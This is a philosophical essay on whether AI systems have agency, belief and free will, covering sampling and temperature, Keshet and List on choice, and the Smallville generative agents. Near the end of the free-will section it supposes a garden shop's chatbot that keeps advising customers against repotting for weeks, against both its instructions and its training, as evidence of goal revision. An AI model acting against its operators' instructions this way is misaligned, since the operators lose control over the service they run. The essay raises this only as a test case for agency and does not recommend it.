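Barandiaran and Almendros list what engineers have added to language models to build AI agents: extra memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and cooperation among several models. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his plans. AI agents have become much better at long tasks since the first versions in 2023, but this does not settle whether they meet the three conditions, because the conditions concern how a system is organized.

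An AI agent might manage a warehouse's stock. A timer starts it every hour, and it checks the shelves, orders whatever is missing and saves a note about any supplier who delivered late. These additions to the language model improve the system's score on interactional asymmetry, because its output now determines much of its later input. An order today, for example, changes what is on the shelves tomorrow. The system also changes some of the conditions p in the equations when it opens an account with a new supplier. Barandiaran and Almendros agree that such additions shift the balance toward the model, but they don't think this is enough for genuine agency.

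Memory does less to make the system an individual. It gives the system a history that other copies of the same model lack, which makes it easier to say which system we are talking about. But the notes don't keep the system in existence. Someone else pays for the server, and if the notes disappeared, the program would run as before with less information. Self-evaluation doesn't give the AI agent norms of its own either. The agent can check whether the shelves are full, but the people who run the warehouse set that goal.

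A more radical change would make the system responsible for its own upkeep. For example, it could rent a server with money it earns by trading, and stop running if the money runs out. A bad trade would then be bad for it somewhat as poison is bad for a bacterium. It still would not produce its own hardware or weights, but it would come closer to meeting the conditions for individuality and norms. Barandiaran and Almendros do not rule out that digital systems could one day become agents.

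This example also shows a drawback of their view. If two programs made exactly the same trades, one on a prepaid server and the other on a server it had to pay for, only the second would even be a candidate for agency. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept this, because they think judgments based on behavior alone are much less secure than those based on a system's organization. Someone who wants to predict what the two programs will do next has less reason to accept it.

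### Floridi's weaker standard

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require much less. They count a system as an agent if it is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). The system doesn't need a metabolism or norms of its own. They use this definition to argue that artificial systems can take part in moral situations without having minds.

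On their account, a system has these features only at a chosen level of abstraction, meaning a description that includes some facts and leaves out others. A chatbot that takes in a correction looks adaptable to someone who sees only the conversation, but not to an engineer who knows that its weights haven't changed. An ordinary thermostat is interactive but follows the same rule all winter, while one that learns when the household gets up has a better claim to be adaptable.

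Floridi later described language models as "agency without intelligence" because, in his view, they can act successfully without understanding anything. Barandiaran and Almendros instead think language models are better understood as collective intelligence without agency, because the models draw on what very many people have written but have no purposes of their own.

The philosopher Maud van Lier gives a more direct reply in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), arguing that ChatGPT does not produce meaningful text on its own. A user has to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and ask for changes, so the act belongs to the human and the machine together, and the human supplies the understanding. This reasonably describes someone drafting a letter with a chatbot, but it fits the warehouse system less well, because nobody reads most of what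 that system writes.

Van Lier also objects that Floridi and Sanders count too many things as agents. They first define an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and they acknowledge that this definition does not distinguish a man called Jan from an earthquake. She replies that "cause" and "force" already describe what Jan and the earthquake share, and that "agent" is useful because it marks Jan's control over what he does. This is a fair criticism of the opening definition, but it is less damaging to the three criteria, since an earthquake does not seem to change the rules it follows.

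### A stricter threshold

Other philosophers have proposed studying the dimensions and degrees of agency in AI systems instead of asking whether they cross a threshold. In reply, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a threshold because calling something an agent changes how people treat it. We rely on machines, but we don't trust them as we trust people, because we don't expect them to have our well-being at heart. If a system merely resembles an agent, we should keep checking its work.

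They want a threshold that humans and higher animals pass and that does not exclude machines from the start. They therefore leave out both consciousness and life. For them, an agent is something that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. Three factors limit what is up to an agent:

- its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual
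- its adaptive repertoire, meaning the ways in which it can interact with its environment, which it can extend
- its external environment

These factors influence the agent's actions and goals, which change the factors in turn. An agent must also be able to develop new goals while it pursues its original ones. A capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone to get food, and may then start trying to open any object it finds. Someone who knows capuchins can predict roughly, but not exactly, what this one will do, because its own past has shaped it.

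Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that single-celled organisms have this kind of autonomy. A cell's response to light, they say, seems to depend entirely on its type and not on its own past experience. The organism that Barandiaran and colleagues treat as a paradigm agent therefore fails Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's test.

Tools and memory matter much more under this model, because they supply a repertoire and a history. Coscientist, for example, is a language model that Boiko and colleagues connected in 2023 to a web search, technical documents, a program for running code and real laboratory equipment. Given a short request to carry out a chemical reaction, it could look up suitable conditions, calculate the quantities, read how to operate a device that heats and shakes samples, and run the experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not consider it an agent, because it had only those four tools and its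 memory reset after each experiment. They think the characters in Smallville, a simulated town, fit their model, but only within the simulation. They propose combining the characters' lasting memory with Coscientist's access to the real world, and letting the system create new tools for itself.

AI agents that save notes between tasks and write new programs for their own use now have much of what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil asked for. It is less clear that they form new goals. An AI agent may decide to compare three suppliers, but this is a step toward the goal someone gave it. The monkey that cracks open inedible objects is no longer just looking for food. To meet this threshold, the warehouse system would need to start pursuing something because of what had happened to it, not just because doing so helped fill the shelves.

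The two demanding accounts rank the same systems in opposite ways. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not. An AI agent with a lasting memory has a much better chance of qualifying under van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account than under Barandiaran and colleagues'. They disagree about where agency begins, not about how either system works. Barandiaran and colleagues think it begins with having something at stake, while van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think it begins with an individual history that shapes what the system does and wants.

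### Frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) think such disagreements are unavoidable because nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. Most of them are at Google DeepMind, and they work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They split the last of the three conditions into having a goal and adapting behavior to pursue it. Using a thermostat as their main example, they argue that each of the resulting four properties depends on a choice.

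We first have to choose where to draw the boundary between a system and its environment. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick can count as part of the person using it or as part of the world, depending on the activity. We can also draw a thermostat's boundary in several places, which changes its inputs and outputs. If the boundary encloses only the switch, the sensor's reading is an input and the output is an electrical signal. If it also encloses the boiler, the output is heat.

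We also have to choose which variables to include when we look for the source of an action. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we don't usually say that the wall acted, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues cite work on finding agents in causal models, which showed that the answer can depend on this choice. In a model of the thermostat that contains only the switch and the room's temperature, the switch turns on the heat. If we add the resident's hand on the dial, the switch looks more like a link between the resident and the boiler.

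The third choice concerns goals. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees". In the same spirit, we could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Reinforcement learning has a precise version of this problem. Suppose we try to work out a system's goal from its behavior by finding rewards that would make this behavior the best possible. The value of a course of behavior is

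V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is a reward and γ reduces the weight of later ones. If every reward is zero, V is zero whatever the system does, so every behavior is equally good. A reward of zero is therefore consistent with anything we could observe. To say that a system is really pursuing something, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple explanations or, as Dennett suggests, asking whether talk of goals is useful.

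Finally, we have to decide which changes count as adapting. A thermostat turns the heat on at 18 degrees and off at 21, so its output adapts to the room. But its rule never changes, so by a stricter standard it does not adapt. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame, because it consists of these properties and each of them depends on the frame.

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" describes the choices that make up a frame as arbitrary, but its argument supports a weaker conclusion. It shows that we need to make some choices before we can answer whether a system is an agent, but not that any choice is as good as another. The paper offers no formal proof and leaves open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Two of its claims are only that there are some systems for which two reasonable frames give opposite answers, so a rock may still fail to be an agent in every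 frame that anyone would have a reason to use.

Agency can be compared to speed. A passenger walking through a train moves at different speeds relative to the train and to the ground, but once we choose one of these reference points, her speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, once we specify a thermostat's boundary and its supposed goal, we can test it by opening a window in January. A working thermostat will turn on the heat, and a broken one will do nothing different. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another, and nobody has produced such rules for agency.

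Barandiaran and colleagues could also object to the first step. The original condition was that a system produce its own boundary, but Abel and colleagues require only that it have one. A bacterium makes its membrane whether or not anyone is observing it, so an observer who draws the boundary elsewhere leaves out something real. Abel and colleagues could reply that giving special importance to self-made boundaries is itself a choice. It is, but there are reasons for that choice, and people can argue about whether they are good.

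The dispute also depends on what we want from a theory of agency. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) report in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* that an earlier critic found the three conditions hard to express mathematically and proposed interpreting systems from the outside, as if they had beliefs and desires. Ohmura and colleagues object that predicting what a system will do is different from finding the mechanism that makes it act. If we want to predict behavior, we can reasonably choose whichever interpretation predicts best, but to learn what starts an action we have to examine how the system works, and this rules out some interpretations.

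Agency is therefore relative to a frame, but not arbitrary, provided that people state their frame and have reasons for it. Where the frame draws a chatbot's boundary also affects what can count as acting against its makers' intentions. If the system is the language model alone, the system prompt is part of its surroundings, and the model can depart from it. If the system is the model together with its prompt, a reply that ignores the prompt looks more like a conflict inside the system. If the system also includes the employees who write the prompt and monitor the replies, the company itself has produced a reply it didn't want. Each description can be correct, but a company shouldn't treat the chatbot as part of its service in advertisements and as a separate party when a customer complains.

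## One prompt answered twice: unpredictability, random sampling and choice

A chatbot may give two different answers to the same question. This can give the impression that it could have gone either way and chose its answer. For example, suppose two customers ask a garden shop's chatbot, which answers in one word, whether to repot a fern this week. They type the same words to the same model, but one gets "yes" and the other gets "no".

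### From scores to a word

A language model first gives each possible next piece of text a score, which can be any number. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of option i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the people running the model choose. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

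Suppose the only options are "yes" with a score of 2, "maybe" with 1 and "no" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two runs agree if both produce "yes", both produce "maybe" or both produce "no". The chance of that is 0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09², or about 0.51, so the runs differ about 49 percent of the time. Other temperatures give different results (all figures are rounded):

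| Temperature | "yes" | "maybe" | "no" | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 61% |

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the most probable word is chosen more often. As T approaches zero, the probability of "yes" approaches 1. Makers can also drop unlikely options before the draw. If they keep only the two most probable words, "no" becomes impossible and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.73. Long replies are much more likely to differ between runs than single words are. If a reply had ten words, each with the same probabilities as this one, two runs at temperature 1 would produce the same reply only about once in 800 attempts.

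To make the draw, the software takes a number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.67 gives "yes", anything from there to 0.91 gives "maybe", and anything higher gives "no". These numbers usually come from a small program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number, called the seed. If the makers fix the seed, the sequence is the same each time, and so is the reply. The customer who got "no" got it because her number was above 0.91, and that number didn't depend on her fern.

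The model calculates the same scores whether or not the seed is fixed, so it would be strange if it chose its answer in one case and not in the other.

Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining differences to rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Companies process many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two words have nearly equal scores, the word the model picks can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

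### What makers cannot foresee

Random sampling is only one reason why makers cannot foresee what a system will do. The makers may also be unable to work through the system's calculation before it does, or they may not know what the model learned in training. People call all three problems "unpredictability", but each has a different remedy.

Makers can predict the combined results of many random draws quite well. Suppose the garden shop sells pots, so its system prompt includes an instruction to recommend repotting, and this produces the scores above. Out of 1,000 customers, about 90 will get "no". The shop cannot tell which ones, but if it knows the odds and leaves the temperature at 1, it has accepted that some customers will get the wrong answer. The draw determines which customers get "no", but the scores make that answer possible, so they are the place to look for signs that the model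 is working against the shop.

A chess engine can be unpredictable without any randomness. It may play the same move every time it faces the same position, yet its programmers cannot say in advance what that move will be, because they would have to search through as many lines of play as the engine does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) point out in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* that the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had to give up predicting its particular moves to make it play better than any human, though they could still expect it to win.

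Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this kind of knowledge in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. He doesn't need to know where they started, only that the friend wants him to catch his flight and is good enough at finding the way. A reader's comment on the essay contrasts this with a pinball machine. The ball's path is random too, but anyone who knows the odds at each pin can work out that it will reach the bottom, without supposing that it wants to get there. In principle, a complete table of the odds of every move in every position would also predict Kasparov's results. Nobody could compile such a table, but knowing that he wants to win is enough to predict them.

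A chess engine's makers want it to find moves they didn't foresee, so an unforeseen action isn't necessarily against its makers' intentions. An outcome can also be foreseen and unwanted, like the garden shop's 90 wrong answers.

Not knowing what training produced causes more trouble. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it was playing to win because they had built it to do so. The makers of a language model know what they rewarded, but several different habits could have earned the same reward. Similarly, a passenger whose driver has always gone to the airport can't tell whether he was heading for the airport or for the café next door. Fixing the random seed or using a faster computer won't show the makers which habit the model learned. Running the model on a prompt shows what it does there but reveals little about prompts they haven't tried, so they have to examine the model itself or test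 it in situations where the possible habits would lead to different behavior.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's surprises

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." Many people still say this about chatbots.

Turing (1950) considered a version of the objection in which a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", largely because he calculated carelessly. He would assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget that he had assumed it, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise us make a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who suppose that anyone who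 learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were true, a chess engine's programmers would know its moves as soon as they finished the program.

This is a good answer to the claim about surprise, but Lovelace had written about originating things. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* rightly calls the substitution "peculiar". Whether something surprises us depends on what we know and how carefully we think, so even a bus timetable can surprise us. Turing expected critics to credit his surprises to his own creativity and not to the machine. He replied only that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much creativity.

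Turing's remarks on learning machines come closer to Lovelace's point. He proposed building a simple "child" program and educating it with rewards, punishments and instructions. He predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behavior. He thought it would then be strange to insist that the machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. Today's makers are in a similar position, because they can train a model to write a passable sonnet without knowing how to write down the steps.

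A defender of Lovelace could reply that the sonnet still comes from the training text and the rewards, so the machine has originated nothing. Turing answered this objection by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teachers. His answer removes an objection to machines, but it does not establish that a trained model originates anything in the sense that matters for agency, which is being the author of what it does.

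Turing also warned against reading too much into human unpredictability. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a new number. An observer could study it for years, find no rule, and wrongly conclude that there wasn't one. Our failure to find laws that govern human behavior is likewise poor evidence that there are none.

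Elsewhere in the paper, he described something very close to sampling: a digital computer imitating a differential analyzer, a calculating machine whose answers vary slightly. Asked for the value of π, the computer could pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Picking this way doesn't involve weighing one value against another.

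### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes the same point about language models as part of a larger argument. It concerns models built as transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots, and has this structure:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs intentional states of its own, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
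3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers have neither intentional states of their own nor the ability to regard actions as theirs.
5. Transformers therefore cannot be morally responsible.

Keshet uses "commitment" to mean that an agent can stand by an action, justify it or take it back. Someone who lies to a friend has committed herself to a course of action and can answer for it, unlike someone who knocks over a child during an epileptic seizure.

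Here, "intentional" is a technical term for a state that is about something. When a woman sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog, and it means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, but its intentionality is derived, meaning that it depends on people using or interpreting the thermometer that way. If the air is really at 15°C, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks a chatbot's sentences have this derived kind of meaning, so the "yes" about the fern is advice to the customer who reads it but means nothing to the model.

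He is right that, in sampling, "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". The random draw that gave the garden shop's two customers different answers used the model's probabilities but nothing else the model had computed, and no information about ferns or the customers.

This defeats one argument for choice but does not show that no choice took place. A couple who toss a coin to decide between two restaurants still chose which restaurants to consider and agreed to follow the result. If a language model makes choices, it must make them in computing the scores, and the draw at the end doesn't affect whether it made any. At temperature zero there is no draw, and it would be just as unclear whether the model chose. Keshet's case therefore depends on his fourth premise.

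He supports it partly by describing how training works. The model learns to predict the next word of existing text, so in his view it picks up statistical regularities in language without grasping meaning or truth. He adds that makers use sampling only after training. The first stage of training doesn't use sampling, but post-training commonly rewards answers that the model produced by sampling. When the reward is for correct mathematics, truth affects what the model learns. This removes part of Keshet's evidence that a model cannot understand what it writes, though it doesn't prove that a model can.

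Keshet also relies on two older arguments. John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols according to rules is not enough to understand them. Stevan Harnad added in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols never connect to the world, as if someone tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Many models now take in images and sound as well as text. Keshet replies that they often fail to use these inputs and produce fabricated content from the text alone, but that is a flaw in current models that better engineering could fix.

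### Functionalists, compatibilists and brains

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, a belief that it is raining is a state that rain tends to produce and that, together with a wish to stay dry, leads to taking an umbrella. It makes no difference whether neurons or chips play the role. Keshet replies that a system can match human inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But most functionalists also require the right internal organization, which a machine that looked up every answer in a gigantic table would lack. To answer them, Keshet would have to say what a state needs, beyond the right internal role, to mean something to the system that has it.

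Compatibilists think people can act freely even if earlier events determine everything they do, as long as the right kind of process produces their actions. The usual candidate is a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts much of this and denies that free will requires randomness. He claims that language models fail the compatibilist's test as well, because statistical correlations govern their output and the models do not recognize reasons as reasons.

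People can check, at least from the outside, whether a chatbot responds to reasons. Suppose a customer adds that the fern's roots are growing out of the pot, and the score for "yes" rises. Another says that she has just repotted it, and "no" now scores higher. A third mentions that the pot is blue, and the scores stay the same. If the chatbot did this reliably across thousands of unfamiliar questions, it would be responding to relevant considerations, even though it learned to do so from statistics. Keshet could say that recognizing a reason requires more than responding to it in the right way. That may be true, but his objection would then rest on the claim that nothing means anything to the model, which was already in dispute, and no longer on the statistics.

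His better example is a model that may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, and in another justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding. People contradict themselves too, but a friend can remind them of what they said earlier, and they will have to defend it or take it back. For a chatbot without saved notes, anything resembling a commitment ends with the conversation. This is a real difference from people, although it concerns memory and consistency, which makers can improve.

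The human brain poses a more general problem for the argument. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that each of us is made of "mindless robots and nothing else", meaning cells. If a complete mechanical description of a system showed that it made no choices, then a complete mechanical description of the brain would show that people make none either. Keshet says that intrinsic intentionality may well have a physical basis, but he takes no position on what that basis is. Without knowing what gives human thoughts their meaning, it is hard to be sure that a transformer lacks it. A fair conclusion is that nobody has given good grounds for thinking that models have intrinsic intentionality, which is weaker than Keshet's claim that their design rules it out.

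*Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) sensibly suggests considering a system's architecture and behavior together. Behavior alone can mislead us, because a model trained on human writing will sound like a person whatever goes on inside it. If we look only at the architecture, we can see how the model computes its scores but not what it has learned to compute.

### Free will as a checklist

List reaches a much more favorable conclusion about AI. He defines free will by three conditions:

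- Intentional agency. The system acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities. It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control. Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

He points out that judges already draw such distinctions. They treat a planned crime as a free act, but not harm caused while sleepwalking, and they never ask whether the criminal could have broken the laws of physics. Following Dennett, List holds that if assuming a system meets the conditions explains its behavior better than the alternatives do, that is evidence that it meets them.

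List argues that whether a computer running a fixed program has alternative possibilities depends on the level of description. At the finest level, the model's weights, the prompt and a draw of 0.95 together fix the answer "no". A coarser description might mention only the customer's question and the model's leaning toward "yes", which leaves all three answers open. List thinks the coarser level is the relevant one for explaining what an agent does.

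This condition alone is so easy to meet that a tossed coin meets it. The force and angle of the toss fix how the coin will land, but the coarser description "someone tossed a coin" leaves both heads and tails open. No one thinks coins have free will, and List can exclude them because they have no beliefs or goals. His argument, like Keshet's, therefore depends mostly on whether the system has intentional states.

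List's condition of causal control requires that the agent would not have acted without the intention, and would have acted the same way with the same intention in similar circumstances. Even if we generously count the model's leaning toward "yes" as an intention, that leaning produces "yes" only two times in three at temperature 1, 87 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, and always near zero. Random draws therefore weaken control, and a chatbot that always gave the same answer would be a better candidate for free will than one that varied. The draws matter less if they affect only the wording, since two replies can differ in almost every word and still give the same advice.

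List also denies that free agents must be hard to predict. He doesn't like alcohol, so his friends know he will order something else at a restaurant, but the choice is still his. *Free will as structured unpredictability* (2026) disagrees and defines free will as a capacity for meaningful, autonomous choice that no deterministic prediction can capture. On that definition, a woman who reliably refuses bribes seems less free than one who wavers. List's view is more plausible here, because her reliability comes from what she cares about.

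List does not want to credit simple machines with free will. A thermostat "chooses" when to turn on the heat, and a chess computer "chooses" the move it rates highest, but List says we can explain both just as well without mentioning choice. This is true of the thermostat, but the chess computer is a harder case. A description that maps every position to a next move would be far too large to use, and people who want to predict the result need to know that the machine plays to win. List allows that an AI system may have free will if it is so complex that explanations that don't mention choice are not feasible in practice. A strong chess engine arguably meets that standard too, so his concept of free will is more modest than the phrase suggests.

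In 2025, the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela applied a similar checklist to Voyager, which uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and to the "Spitenik", an invented killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that he found both seemed to meet all the conditions. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* describes those conditions. The system's actions must come from deliberate intentions, not reflex or accident. It must have internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, that give it several real options. Its own states or intentions must cause its actions, which rules out randomness and outside coercion.

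Martela's second condition requires more than List's, since a coarse description alone would not supply foresight. Voyager tests this condition better than a chatbot that answers in one word, because a game offers many ways to reach a goal and bad plans fail. The drone is weaker evidence because it is imaginary. It can illustrate what the conditions would mean for a weapon, but it cannot show that any real machine meets them. Martela's term "functional" free will fits because he is describing how a system works and doesn't claim that it feels anything.

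List and Keshet also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Keshet treats moral responsibility as part of free will, whereas List thinks free will requires neither moral responsibility nor consciousness. He says responsibility requires a further capacity for moral thinking, which most animals lack even though they may have free will in his sense. Someone could therefore agree with List that an AI agent has free will and with Keshet that it is not to blame for anything.

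*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes List for making free will a matter of useful explanation. Its Persian abstract warns, as Timaite and Castelle do, that companies could blame their software. It reserves "strong" free will for systems that can revise their final goals in light of their values, and holds that this requires consciousness and that no current AI system can do it. The warning is reasonable, but the risk that people might misuse a theory doesn't show that the theory is false. The condition is also demanding for humans. A four-year-old who picks the red cup over the blue one has probably never revised a final goal, but most people would still say that she chose.

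Revising a goal would still be much stronger evidence of agency than giving varied answers. If a customer asks the garden shop's chatbot whether healthy plants matter more than selling pots, it may well write "yes". That answer requires no change in its behavior and could be another result of random sampling. The evidence would be harder to explain away if the chatbot then spent weeks advising customers against needless repotting, at any temperature and with any seed, although its instructions and its training both favored selling them pots.

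## The simulated town of Smallville: belief, desire and planning in language models

Keshet and List disagree about whether an AI system can have beliefs and desires. Smallville is a common example among philosophers who think it can. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled this simulated town with 25 characters and ran it for two days of game time. Every character ran on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, but Smallville is still a useful example because the program kept each character's memories and plans as English sentences that anyone can read.

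Park and colleagues wanted the characters to be believable. They write that a character "goes" somewhere or "decides" something, but call this shorthand. They compare the characters to animated Disney figures and say that the characters' behavior does not imply "genuine agency".

### How John came to ask about the music

Each character began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, loves to help people, and lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, who studies music theory. The program split each description into a list of separate memories and then added whatever the character observed. Park and colleagues call this list the memory stream.

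The list soon became too long to give to the model all at once, so the program ranked the memories each time it needed some:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency fell by half a percent for every game hour since the program had last retrieved the memory. Importance was a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gave when the program stored the memory. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush on a date got 8. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. The program put all three on the same scale and passed the memories with the highest combined scores to the model.

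Two other processes added sentences to the stream. Two or three times a game day, the program asked the model to draw general conclusions from a character's recent memories, which Park and colleagues call reflections. Given records of a student called Klaus reading and talking to a librarian, the model concluded that he was dedicated to his research. The program also had the model draft a plan for the day and divide it into hours, then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would have eaten lunch three times, at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

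At 4:56 one afternoon, the game showed Eddy taking a short walk, and the program stored this in John's memory as something he had seen. It then retrieved from John's memory that Eddy was working on a composition for his class and liked to walk in the garden when he was thinking about music. The program gave the model a summary of this and John's description, and prompted it for whether John should react. The model's output was that John could ask Eddy about the composition. The program revised John's plan from that minute on and prompted the model for what he would say, and John asked Eddy how the project was coming along.

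We can seldom check whether people's stated reasons are what moved them, but in Smallville a researcher could delete John's memory of the composition, run the scene again, and see whether he still asked about it. Park and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. They interviewed characters with and without access to parts of their memory, and 100 people ranked the answers by how believable they were. The full system scored 29.89 on a scale made for ranking game players, compared with 26.88 without reflections, 25.64 without reflections or plans, and 21.21 without any of the memory stream. Crowdworkers who wrote answers in character scored 22.95. The memories therefore made a real difference to what the characters said. The rankings don't show that the characters believed anything, since a puppet with a well-written script would also give believable answers.

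In the best-known episode, Park and colleagues gave Isabella, who runs the café, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited customers and friends and got help with decorating. By the end, twelve other characters had heard about the party, and five of them came. Of the other seven, three said they had something else to do, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

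### What AI agents of 2026 add

A Smallville character could only change records in a game, such as its own location or whether the coffee machine was on, but AI agents now act on real files, websites and accounts. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) describes coding agents that divide a large task into smaller ones, write and debug code across several files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. These agents often write out a plan before following it. In Smallville, the researchers' program determined when the model would reflect or plan, whereas today's models usually request their own next step.

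AI agents have less of a past than Isabella did because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, they start each session with no memory of earlier ones unless they have saved notes. They get their goals much as she did. A user tells the coding agent what to build, just as the researchers told Isabella to hold a party.

### Sentences that do the work of beliefs

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that Smallville's characters have beliefs and desires. Most theories, including functionalism, define these states by what they do. The sentence "Eddy is working on a composition" in John's memory stream helps determine what he says and does, as a belief would. Similarly, a sentence in Isabella's description that gives her the goal of having a party functions as a desire.

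Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test this against several theories. Robert Stalnaker, for example, held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Isabella's invitations fit this definition. Jerry Fodor required inner states that can be true or false, that cause behavior, and that mostly follow the generalizations of everyday psychology. The characters' inner states are English sentences, which can be true or false, and the program makes them affect behavior. Fodor thought that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for Smallville's characters this language is English.

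Some theories give a different answer. On Eric Schwitzgebel's account, believing something includes being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a character without experiences would be a borderline case at most. If desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen, a character that feels nothing has no desires. Other theories require beliefs to work as they do in human psychology, and Smallville's program may not work that way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against requiring consciousness for belief. They say we could learn that visiting aliens had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious.

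Their argument is a reply to the objection that a sentence in a file is "just text". The program keeps feeding John's memories into a process that produces his behavior, whereas a sentence on a fridge door does nothing until someone reads it.

Some details from Smallville weaken the match. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the party's host met every resident, but news of the party reached only half the town. This is a minor problem, because a disposition can be real without always succeeding. Also, some of what the characters "know" is not in their files. Yuriko described her neighbor Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, because the model had learned about the eighteenth-century economist of that name. A list of the sentences in her memory would therefore leave out part of what guides her.

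The third is that characters gave up their own wishes easily. Other characters suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party. She rarely refused these ideas, though they did not suit her description, and she later said that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that post-training had made the model polite and cooperative. If so, the makers' training conflicted with Isabella's written description, and no aim of her own is needed to explain the result.

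### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's theory is less demanding than Fodor's because it doesn't require any particular kind of inner state. We can predict a thing's behavior from the laws of physics or from what it was designed to do. We can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which we assume that the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behavior we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

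Dennett's view doesn't imply that a thermometer has beliefs, even though we could describe it as believing that it is 22 degrees and wanting to tell us. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, he requires that talk of beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical thing or an artifact does. Such talk doesn't help us predict a thermometer, but it does help us predict Isabella. Someone who knows only that she wants a party can predict that she will mention it to customers and get the café ready. Her conversations that day have little in common apart from that goal.

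However, an observer could also predict Isabella's behavior by imagining a story about a friendly café owner planning a party and asking what would come next. This usually gives the same prediction as asking what would serve her goal. The predictions differ when a good story requires someone to act foolishly, such as when the heroine of a horror film goes down to the cellar alone. If a chatbot's behavior follows the story in such cases, then applying the intentional stance to the character's stated goals is not the best way to predict it.

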